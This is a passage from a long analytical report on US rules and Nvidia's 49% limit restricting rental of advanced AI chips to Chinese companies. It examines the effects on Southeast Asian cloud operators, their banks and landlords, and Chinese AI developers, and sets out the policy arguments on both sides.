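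The timing helps explain why China worded its threat conditionally. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet within days (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A threat without details gave Xi something to bargain with and did not commit China to retaliating before the meeting.

China had carried out a similar threat in August 2026, when it responded to measures by two other US agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists tighter export controls on drone parts and technology, a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and sanctions on six American entities, among other steps. The commerce ministry described these steps as restrained and warned that new US restrictions would bring more countermeasures.

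When reporters asked about Nvidia's limit two weeks earlier, the foreign ministry only called for fair treatment of companies from all countries. Beijing can more easily retaliate against a published act of the US government than against an unconfirmed instruction from a company. The rule also creates a clearer legal risk for cloud operators under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, because an operator that evicts a Chinese tenant to comply with § 744.24 can no longer describe the eviction as a purely commercial decision.

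### Chip provisions in the defense bill

BIS can relax or withdraw the remote access rule without a vote in Congress, so the rule is easier to undo than a statute would be. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step". Congress was considering further chip controls in the annual defense bill, which members use to carry other proposals because it passes nearly every year.

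ChinaTechNews.com named three of these in late November 2026:

- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location.
- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips and would press allied countries to adopt controls as strict as American ones.

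None of them was law in early December, and negotiators could still change or drop them. They also do not directly address a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia.

Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which is not among them, would deal with rentals. It would give BIS explicit authority over remote use, which would strengthen the rule's weakest legal point, the requirement that an operator get a license even if it only changes its tenants.

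## Effects on cloud operators

Many cloud operators with Chinese tenants could not easily absorb the effects of either the US rule or Nvidia's 49% limit, because they had borrowed money to buy their chips and rented them to a few large customers. By late November 2026, some operators in Asia had chips they could no longer rent to the companies they had bought them for. Most of the evidence suggests that the US rule caused this, not Nvidia's limit.

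### Borrowed money and a few large tenants

Neoclouds in Southeast Asia often lease space, power and cooling from a landlord that built the data center, and both usually borrow. The Natixis economist Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that companies in Southeast Asia build only 16% of data-center capacity for themselves, against 48% in the United States. Landlords own the rest and pay for it mainly with bank loans. Syndicated loans, which several banks share, have raised $48 billion for the region's data centers since 2023. One large borrower is DayOne, a Singapore-based landlord. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that seven banks agreed in October 2026 to lend it another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion), doubling its financing in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

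A neocloud's position is riskier. Suppose one in Johor bought 10,000 Blackwell chips in late 2025 for $530 million, based on the price in Megaspeed's records of about $53,000 each with additional components. It borrowed 80% of the money at 10% interest, repayable over four years. It needs about 20 megawatts of capacity, which costs $27 million a year at the rate in Megaspeed's lease with YTL. Its tenants pay $3.50 per chip per hour on long leases, and one Chinese company rents 8,000 of the chips. The loan terms, the rent and the smaller costs are assumptions.

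| Millions of dollars a year | Fully rented | After the Chinese tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from tenants | 307 | 61 |
| Loan payments | 134 | 134 |
| Data-center lease | 27 | 27 |
| Staff, maintenance and insurance | 20 | 20 |
| Electricity | 20 | 4 |
| Left over | 106 | −124 |

Electricity is the only cost in the table that falls when the tenant leaves. The neocloud put in $106 million of its own money, and at this rate it would lose that much in about ten months. It would have to rent out about 4,300 of the 8,000 empty chips at the old price to break even again.

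It also has limited time to do so. Nvidia brings out a better generation of chips roughly every year, and developers then usually pay less for the older ones, so the bank relies on the tenant's contract at least as much as on the chips.

Rents for existing chips rose in 2026, though, which was unusual. At the late-November B300 price of $7.19 an hour, the neocloud would need new tenants for only about 2,000 of the empty chips. The main danger for an operator that had bought early was missing a loan payment before it found those tenants. An operator that bought during the boom may have paid more for its chips and have a smaller financial cushion.

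A refundable deposit can make an operator's loss worse, because an operator that has already spent the money on servers may have to repay it just as the rent stops. Apex's two large deposits with Megaspeed were refundable, and Apex also had a claim on some of the equipment. Who bears the loss depends on the contract, especially on whether either side can end it when a new law prevents the rental.

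### How operators reacted to the 49% limit

Few reactions to Nvidia's limit have been published, and most are anonymous. A Singapore group told the *Financial Times* that non-Chinese customers were hard to find outside the United States. Udinmwen described foreign cloud providers as scrambling and quoted a prediction that the limit "will definitely hurt business".

The Singapore group's complaint is plausible, though the group had an interest in making it. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the market for renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia. The largest American technology companies build much of their own capacity.

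It is unclear how many operators would have broken the limit, because nobody publishes figures on their tenants. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data-center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. Without that assumption, the share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. These figures cover all data centers, including those that do ordinary computing, so the share among neoclouds with advanced Nvidia chips is probably higher.

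The limit gave such operators a reason to offer non-Chinese tenants a discount. In the example above, each chip costs the neocloud about $2.29 an hour when the site is full. If Chinese companies rented 4,900 of its 10,000 chips at $3.50 an hour, it could rent the other 5,100 to non-Chinese companies for as little as $1.14 and still break even. This would meet the limit only if Nvidia counted chips. If it counted revenue, the discount would raise the Chinese share to about 75%.

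The limit exempted existing agreements, so operators that already had Chinese tenants were less affected, at least for a while. In the example, the 8,000-chip lease could have continued.

### The sellers' refusal

According to CNBC's report of November 26, some companies refused to supply neoclouds if any of the capacity from the new chips would go to Chinese companies, a stricter condition than Nvidia's 49% limit. By this account, a neocloud with Chinese tenants on its older chips could still buy new ones for non-Chinese customers.

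Stan's summary of the report does not name the sellers, who could be server makers or distributors. CNBC's two sources are too few to show how common the refusal was.

No published account shows that Nvidia ordered or endorsed it. But Nvidia was reportedly tightening its controls in other ways that week, by stopping server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and asking neoclouds for customer lists. Sellers depend on Nvidia for supply, so they may have acted on what they thought it wanted.

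Sellers also had a good reason of their own to refuse all Chinese business, even the legal part: it was simpler. The US rule lets an operator provide Chinese companies with about 200 B300s without a license, but a seller that relies on this has to be confident about the operator's customers. A seller that supplies 1,000 B300s for $53 million at a 10% profit margin earns $5.3 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale, or $106 million, so a 5% chance of that fine would cancel out the profit, even before the cost of checking the customers.

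An operator that had planned around Nvidia's limit, expecting to rent 49% of its next order of chips to Chinese companies, therefore had to find other tenants for those chips or look for a different seller. It may also have had to act quickly, because Nvidia can take back chips if the data center they are meant for falls behind schedule, according to Faisal's account of reporting by The Information. Such a delay could easily happen if the operator's bank was waiting for a new tenant to sign.

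### B300s for sale and for rent

Some of the chips intended for Chinese tenants soon went up for sale. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a November 25 CNBC report in which three people said sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia GPUs, including thousands of B300s. Two of the three, who were unnamed, said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The third, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the US rule as its reason for selling. He and another person attributed the surge directly to the rule.

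Thousands of chips is a small number in this business. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary alone ordered racks for about 18,000 chips. Several brokers may also have been offering the same chips.

Other operators kept their chips and looked for new tenants. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity, said that Asia-Pacific neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". The chips would stay in Asia, and American developers would use them over a network, as the Chinese tenants would have. Jain declined to name any buyers or sellers.

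The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives these prices for a B300 from Liquid Compute's index:

| Date | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.55 |
| End of October 2026 | $7.72 |
| November 24, 2026 | $7.19 |

The 7% fall in less than a month would cost an operator that rented out 10,000 B300s at the index price about $46 million a year. But the rent was still 58% higher than a year earlier. Jain expects it to keep falling. His company would profit from operators trading their spare capacity, so he is not neutral, although the index covers more than 200 data-center companies.

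New chips were still scarce. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was still studying the new controls but expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply.

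Buyers can face long waits for new chips even while operators in Asia have spare capacity. A company facing a six-month wait for B300s might buy or rent some that are available now, which should help operators with unused chips. But some American customers may want computing power closer to home or on different terms. An operator in Johor also has to keep paying for its building even if Nvidia sends its next chips to other buyers.

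### Landlords and their banks

The effects soon reached landlords such as DayOne, which told its lenders in late November that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne. ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) called DayOne the latest landlord to distance itself from Megaspeed and reported that DayOne's plans for a stock-market listing were on hold.

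DayOne's billings had passed 1 gigawatt by October, according to Hsiao, so Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts was less than 2% of its business. DayOne seems to have cared more about what investors thought of its tenants than about the rent. The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said DayOne had to cut the connection to persuade investors to look at its prospects again.

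ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, matters much more to DayOne. Garcia Herrero writes that DayOne and another landlord, Bridge, together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest data-center companies, and that their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance. If a tenant of that size left, a landlord could lose the income it needs to repay its loans. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest companies and are considering selling all four, but buyers may now offer less. Garcia Herrero writes that deals in Japan are also under review.

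Banks responded quickly by pressing clients to say who used their chips and to prove that they followed the stricter US rules, The Business Times reported. Maybank, Malaysia's largest bank, was reviewing its portfolio. The rating agency S&P warned that pressure on rents, lost customers and extra capital spending would probably make it harder for data-center operators to repay their debts, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026), an article on Johor's dependence on Chinese tenants. Malaysia's government told 117 approved data-center projects to comply with the US rule.

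The banks' total exposure is hard to estimate. Garcia Herrero found $3.6 billion in loans to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese companies. That is less than a tenth of the $48 billion, but she attributes the low figure to scarce data. Southeast Asian banks are the largest known lenders to the region's data centers, with 31% of the syndicated loans, followed by European banks with 19% and Chinese banks with 12%.

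### Separating the effects of the two limits

Nvidia's limit could have affected only new business, so its effects would have appeared slowly. For example, an operator might have signed fewer Chinese tenants for a building due to open in 2027. The US rule also covers existing rentals above its threshold, which need a license by February 17, 2027. An operator with such a tenant had to start planning for an empty site as soon as BIS published the rule.

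The evidence on resale supports this distinction. Duhamel and the seller he cited blamed the US rule, and CNBC reported the surge nine days after BIS announced that rule. By then, Nvidia had been passing on its own limit for some time.

Chinese demand also seems to have continued after the news of Nvidia's limit. On November 12, nine days after the *Financial Times* report, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people saying that Chinese companies were trying to rent more computing power abroad because they worried that the scandal around Jensen Huang would lead Washington to tighten its restrictions. But EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026) reported that by early December the three companies were reconsidering their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and related hardware while they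 waited for details of the new US rules. Operators might therefore lose some Chinese business even if BIS granted them licenses.

The fall in rents is harder to explain. Jain said B300 prices had started falling in October, before BIS announced the rule, so the rule cannot have started the decline unless operators were expecting it. Nvidia's limit might have contributed if operators cut prices to attract non-Chinese tenants, but newly installed chips could have had the same effect. Only the last eight days of the period covered by the 7% figure came after the announcement, and the published prices do not show how much of the fall happened in those eight days.

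DayOne probably broke with Speedmatrix because BIS put Speedmatrix on its Entity List on November 23. DayOne told its lenders that same week that it had decided to drop the tenant, and it would have had reason to do so after the listing even without either limit.

Operators that the US rule does not cover, such as those with data centers inside the United States, would provide better evidence about Nvidia's limit. If any of them had turned away Chinese tenants or lost orders from Nvidia, the limit would be the most likely reason, but the main accounts of the limit do not name one that did.

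## Effects on Chinese AI developers

Chinese companies that rent chips abroad depend on them to different degrees. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, trains on rented chips and expects long delays if it loses them all. DeepSeek already answers many requests on Huawei's chips. By early December 2026, several Chinese developers were changing their plans for 2027, and Moonshot had given up a large rental deal. Published accounts link these changes to the US rule, but none links a specific loss to Nvidia's 49% limit.

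### Which work needs chips abroad

Renting works well for training because a developer needs a large cluster for only weeks or months. Stan writes that many Chinese developers train on capacity they rent outside China, though nobody seems to have published what share of Chinese training is done this way.

Inference needs chips continuously, but it can run on many types of chip in many places. Distance is a small obstacle. A signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back, while TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a median wait of 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin. A developer could therefore serve Chinese users from Singapore, but Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, and Chinese chips can do this work in China. For users in other countries, chips outside China are the more natural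 choice.

### What is known about each developer

Moonshot's dependence on computing rented abroad is the best documented. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, calls the company especially exposed because it trains its models this way. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He made the allegation in a post on X, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com.

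By early November, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that it mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. Nvidia's limit could have caused this search, since it gave Chinese tenants a reason to look for operators with many other customers. However, no source makes that connection, and a general shortage of chips in Asia would explain the search just as well.

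The US rule had a clearer effect. In the week BIS announced it, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-October price of $7.72 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 740 B300s for three years. At $3.50, a plausible rate for a long lease, it would rent about 1,600. Both numbers are well above the roughly 200 B300s that a data center can provide to Chinese companies without a license. Nvidia had been telling partners about its own limit for some time, but the deal was apparently still going ahead until BIS acted. The Indonesian operator may have had enough non-Chinese customers to stay within Nvidia's limit, or may have signed before the limit applied.

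Renting in Europe would only partly help Moonshot, because the US threshold applies there too. Small rentals below the threshold would help it more with inference than with training.

Alibaba has the largest documented rentals. Its subsidiary Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also links to a report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. Neither fact shows how Alibaba used the chips. It develops the Qwen models, but it also runs a large cloud business and could have passed some of the capacity on to its customers.

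The landlords DayOne and Bridge are linked to China mainly through ByteDance, and their buildings can hold any kind of server. ByteDance also owns TikTok, so it would need data centers abroad even without US export controls. The US rule's exception for recommender systems could cover any rented chips that ByteDance uses to choose which videos people see.

| Developer | Reported chips abroad | Reported use | Reported alternatives |
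|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rents abroad, allegedly including GB300s in Thailand | Training; sought inference capacity in Europe | Plans to approach Chinese chipmakers |
| Alibaba | Billions of dollars in contracts through Apex | Unknown | Moving part of its 2027 budget to Chinese suppliers |
| ByteDance | Large tenant of landlords in Southeast Asia | Unknown | Moving part of its 2027 budget to Chinese suppliers |
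| Tencent | Agreement with Oracle for 100,000 chips | Unknown | May move up to half of its Nvidia budget |
| Z.ai | Unknown, but the US rule could delay its next model | Probably training | Its own data center with Chinese chips |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Runs a current model on Huawei's Ascend 950 |

### The price of a B300 server in China

Black-market prices give a rough idea of how scarce Nvidia's best chips are in China. In October 2026, B300 hardware that cost about $600,000 abroad sold for about $2.8 million in China, or 4.7 times as much. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, describes the unit as a rack, while the headline of Udinmwen's article refers to a "$2.8 million chip markup". Dividing the prices by the number of chips shows which unit makes sense:

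| If the unit is | Price per chip abroad | Price per chip in China |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | $600,000 | $2,800,000 |
| A server with 8 chips | $75,000 | $350,000 |
| A rack with 72 chips | $8,300 | $39,000 |

In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered GB300 racks for about $53,000 per chip, including additional components. Only the eight-chip server comes close to that price. If $2.8 million bought a whole 72-chip rack, the chips would be cheaper on the Chinese black market than from an ordinary supplier.

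Later articles do refer to servers. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a price of up to $3.4 million in late November, five to six times the US price. This implies a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000, which fits the October figure. The Taiwanese article *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cites a price of $3 million from the *South China Morning Post*.

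These may be asking prices that few people pay, since sellers can quote a price without having stock. Ferreira writes that Blackwell chips are easy to find in Shenzhen if one asks the right person, but 方 reports that resellers there said B300 servers had sold out and buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

Even so, the October server price of $2.8 million suggests that some buyers did not see renting abroad as a good substitute. Renting eight B300s at $7.72 an hour each cost about $541,000 a year, so the same money would have rented them for more than five years. Anyone who bought a server instead probably needed the chips in China, wanted to keep their use secret or expected to lose access to rented ones.

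The price is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese developers lack. It includes payment for the smugglers' risk, so it can rise when police catch more smugglers, even if developers need no more chips than before. Some buyers are not Chinese. Stan reports that a Shenzhen vendor told the *South China Morning Post* he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Nobody knows how many servers are sold at these prices.

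The shortage also predates the reports of Nvidia's limit. By June 2026, the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*).

Rents are better evidence of what changed in November. 方 reports that the rent for a B300 inside China rose by nearly 10% after mid-November because customers who could not get hardware rented it instead. Abroad, rents fell by 7% between the end of October and November 24. A general change in demand for AI computing would probably have moved both in the same direction, whereas a barrier between the two markets would make them diverge, as they did. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and rents abroad had started falling before BIS announced its rule. The Chinese market is also unusual because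 the US has not opened Blackwell sales to China, so most B300s for rent there are probably smuggled.

### How long the delays could be

Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor, K4, would normally be due around January 2027. Constantin estimates that K4 would come out around mid-2027 if Moonshot is cut off.

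Neither Nvidia's limit nor the US rule cuts Moonshot off entirely, because both leave room for some rentals to Chinese companies. A simple model gives an idea of what a partial loss would do. Suppose that two of the six months go to work that does not depend on computing power, and that the time for the rest is inversely proportional to the computing power available. If c is the share of its usual computing power that Moonshot still has, then:

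interval in months = 2 + 4 ÷ c

An interval of 12 months means c = 0.4. On these assumptions, Moonshot would still get 40% of its usual computing power from chips in China, with the other 60% coming from abroad.

| Share of overseas computing Moonshot keeps | Interval between major models |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 months |
| 80% | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 7.7 months |
| 20% | 9.7 months |
| 0% | 12.0 months |

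Losing the first half of the overseas computing adds less than two months, while losing the second half adds more than four. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the last chips lost would matter most under any similar assumptions. Moonshot's estimate is therefore not a forecast of the 49% limit's effect. If operators with few Chinese customers accepted Moonshot as a customer, the limit might not delay it.

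Moonshot could also keep to its schedule by training a smaller model, which would lower quality instead of delaying the release.

Such delays are hard to interpret because distillation has also become harder for Chinese developers. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can save a developer a lot of computing and research. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission, and Constantin reports that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made their models harder to distill, and Moonshot has begun using models from Google and Meta instead.

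Z.ai, another Beijing developer, missed its November 2026 target for releasing its GLM-5.5 model. One person cited by The Business Times blamed part of the delay on the new safeguards against distillation and said the US computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late before the rule could have had much effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also treats the loss of chips and the loss of distillation as parts of the same problem.

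### Huawei's chips

Huawei's chips are the most developed alternative to renting Nvidia's. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. TechNode reports that over two hours of operation, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens (pieces of text such as words or parts of words), and the model produced about 138 tokens a second for each answer.

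The chips had much less to do than the length of the requests suggests. Users often send the same long document or conversation again with a short addition, so DeepSeek stores its earlier calculations and reuses them. In those two hours it could do this for 97.2% of the input, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily. The chips therefore had to process only this many new tokens per request:

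98,400 × 2.8% ≈ 2,800

Operators of Nvidia chips use the same technique, so it is legitimate. But the figures do not show how well the Ascend 950 would process 98,000 new tokens. Neither account gives the number of chips DeepSeek used, so readers cannot calculate whether an answer costs more or less than on Nvidia's hardware.

DeepSeek's figures also concern only inference. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told the newspaper that inference is easier to adapt to a particular chip because the model's weights stay largely fixed. He expects that moving more inference to Chinese chips could free high-end chips for developing new models. Huawei's chips could thus ease a shortage of training chips if a developer now runs inference on Nvidia chips that it could use for training instead. A developer that rents chips abroad only for training would gain little.

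Software is another obstacle. Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that engineers have for years tuned most inference software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that adapting it to Huawei's chips took a lot of time. Other companies can now build on DeepSeek's work, but Zhong said DeepSeek had not released some components of its service, including parts of the storage system that saved it so much calculation. The program behind DeepSeek's services still supports Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported in October.

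Supply may be the biggest limit, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The figures Tang and Tran cited imply that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026.

Many developers are turning to Chinese chips at the same time. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Faisal reports in *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips* (2026) that Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its budget, though none of the three has settled on an amount. Moonshot, a much smaller company, would have to compete with them for the same chips. Z.ai is further along because it has already switched on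 part of its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

### Licensed chips and desktop cards

Chinese companies can also buy some Nvidia chips legally, perhaps just under a million H200s by the estimate that Tang and Tran cited. For the 16-bit calculations often used in training, an H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 and a B300 about 40,000, so a million H200s would have the computing power of roughly 400,000 B300s. By comparison, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered about 70,000 advanced chips in all.

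Licensed sales could in theory replace a lot of rental, but the licenses have many conditions and Beijing has approved imports selectively. Buyers who could not find B300s in Shenzhen turned to black-market H200s, which suggests that legal H200s were still hard to get in late November. Replacing each B300 with two or three H200s also takes more electricity, space and connections between chips.

According to 方, President Trump has said the US might allow sales of Blackwell chips in China in two or three years, once newer hardware is out, by which time they would no longer be Nvidia's best chips.

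Some companies make do with weaker hardware. Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* (2026) mentions Chinese companies that train models on desktop GPUs, and James describes buyers who repurpose gaming cards. These cards are fast for their price, but they have less memory than data-center chips and slower links to each other. They can train small models or adapt existing ones, but are poorly suited to very large training runs. Downing reports that even the cards that comply with US rules were in short supply in early November.

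### Beijing's ban on foreign chips

China's government has also limited the supply of foreign chips. In late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers to support Chinese suppliers, Stan reports. A developer that uses such a data center therefore must use Chinese chips, even if the US would license an H200 for the site.

Stan describes the ban as covering data centers that receive state money, so it would not stop a private company from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It may even have encouraged this by leaving developers fewer places in China to find Nvidia's chips. In the short term, state-funded data centers take Chinese chips that Moonshot or Tencent might now want, but over time the ban gives Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market and more experience with customers.

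US and Chinese policies both push Chinese developers toward Chinese chips, so it is hard to say how much of the move is due to US restrictions. Tencent might have shifted part of its budget anyway, but the timing of its review suggests that the US rule at least sped up the shift.

### Getting more from fewer chips

A developer with fewer chips can also look for methods that need less computing. On November 23, while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. GLM-5.5 is to have about three trillion.

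A model with four times as many parameters as another needs about four times as much computing to train, if both use the same training data and the same share of their parameters for each token. A design that made up for that difference would be worth more than many rental contracts. But once Z.ai's method becomes known, an American competitor with plenty of chips could apply it to a larger model. Efficiency therefore helps a Chinese developer reach a given level of ability sooner, but does less to help it catch up with competitors that have more computing power.

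### What later data could show

A month after the *Financial Times* report, it was too early to measure the effect of either limit on Chinese models. A large model takes months to train, so those released in late 2026 were mostly trained with computing power that developers had before November. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the US threshold also have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and some of their tenants may be using the time to finish training runs.

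The release dates of Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 will be the first visible signs of the rule's effect. A January 2027 release of K4 would suggest that Moonshot had found enough computing power or had finished most of the training before the rule. A mid-year release would fit Moonshot's warning, but it could also result from trouble with distillation. Readers would need to know how much computing the model used and where it was done to distinguish the rule's effect from distillation trouble, and developers do not always publish this.

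BIS's licensing decisions after February will matter more than any single release. If it approves most applications, Chinese developers may face little more than delays and paperwork. If it refuses nearly all of them, the gap between B300 rental prices in China and abroad should widen, and Tencent and Alibaba should report more spending on Chinese hardware in their 2027 accounts.

None of these figures would isolate the effect of Nvidia's 49% limit, because the US rule is stricter for any large operator outside the United States. Rents could help if someone collected them by type of customer. An operator near the limit needs a non-Chinese tenant for every Chinese one, so it would charge Chinese companies more for the same chip in the same building. A price gap of this kind at data centers inside the United States, where the US rule does not seem to apply, would be good evidence that the limit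 was raising the price of computing power for Chinese developers.

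## Arguments for and against limiting rental to Chinese companies

Nobody can yet measure what either limit does to Chinese AI models, so the debate rests largely on predictions. The case for limits comes mainly from members of Congress, the Trump administration and American think tanks. It has four premises:

1. Advanced computing power largely decides who can build the strongest AI models.
2. Developers can get that power by renting chips as well as by owning them.
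3. The Chinese state and military can use the models that Chinese companies build.
4. Limits on rental take away more computing power than Chinese companies can replace.

Together, these four premises imply that limits would slow the development of AI for the Chinese military. Nvidia, cloud operators and the Chinese government mostly object to the side effects of limits, so a person could accept the premises and still oppose a limit.

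### How much computing power matters

*Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, argues that China already has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, and that computing power is one of the few scarce resources its AI developers need that other countries can withhold. The think tank attributes 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to American companies, including 67% to Nvidia alone. These shares seem to count chips by who designed them, so they show how much influence the United States has over the supply of chips, not how much computing power American developers have.

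The AI policy think tank IAPS estimates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as much computing power as Colossus 2, one of the largest American AI data centers, had in March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month. These estimates of capacity do not show how much better DeepSeek's models would become.

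Moonshot reportedly expects that it would need twice as long between major models without overseas computing. This is more direct evidence about whether chips matter than the usual counterexample, DeepSeek, which built highly capable models with limited computing power. DeepSeek did so partly on Nvidia's H800, so its success doesn't show that a developer can do without American chips.

The Decoder reports that Jensen Huang pointed to other advantages when he told the *Financial Times* that China "will win" the AI race, citing its energy costs and flexible regulation. Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China, and he said this after President Trump had reaffirmed a ban on such sales. Also, cheap Chinese electricity helps only developers that have chips in China, not those that rent them in Malaysia.

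The evidence supports a weaker premise, that a developer with less computing power takes longer or builds a less capable model. American Action Forum draws a similar conclusion from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Those controls delayed the bloc's access to the technology but did not prevent it.

### Renting compared with owning

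Rented chips do the same calculations as owned ones. Representative Mike Lawler, who wrote the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese businesses, including AI start-ups, Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Both companies, along with smaller cloud companies, have a commercial interest in keeping this business legal.

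Renting chips is a weaker substitute for owning them in some military work. An army is unlikely to want to run a command system on chips in Malaysia, where the operator could cut it off and might be able to see its data. But a company could train a model there, download the weights and pass them to the army. So the premise that renting can replace owning holds best for training, which the government says it most wants to prevent.

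### From commercial models to military ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the remote access rule that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. The rule covers commercial companies because the government does not think it can separate them from the military. IAPS makes the same argument about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. It says scholars have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Procurement records also show interest in using AI for surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes.

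A tender shows that the military wants a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool works or that it needed a better model. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so the military can use them without the company's help. Supporters of limits can reply that nobody can control who uses published weights, so the training of models has to be restricted instead. But the Chinese military can also download American and European open models, which a limit on rental doesn't affect.

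BIS exempted recommender systems, so it accepts that some uses are harmless. Any limit based on a customer's nationality will also affect Chinese companies that design medicines or translate films. Chinese models can serve the military, as the case for limits assumes, but how much rental contributes to this is unknown.

### What could replace the rented chips

The last premise depends on how much computing Chinese companies can get in other ways. IAPS estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 890,000 H200s to China, and that these would raise the country's processing power by more than 250% over what it would otherwise have in 2026. The existing amount must then be equivalent to at most this many H200s:

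890,000 ÷ 2.5 = 356,000

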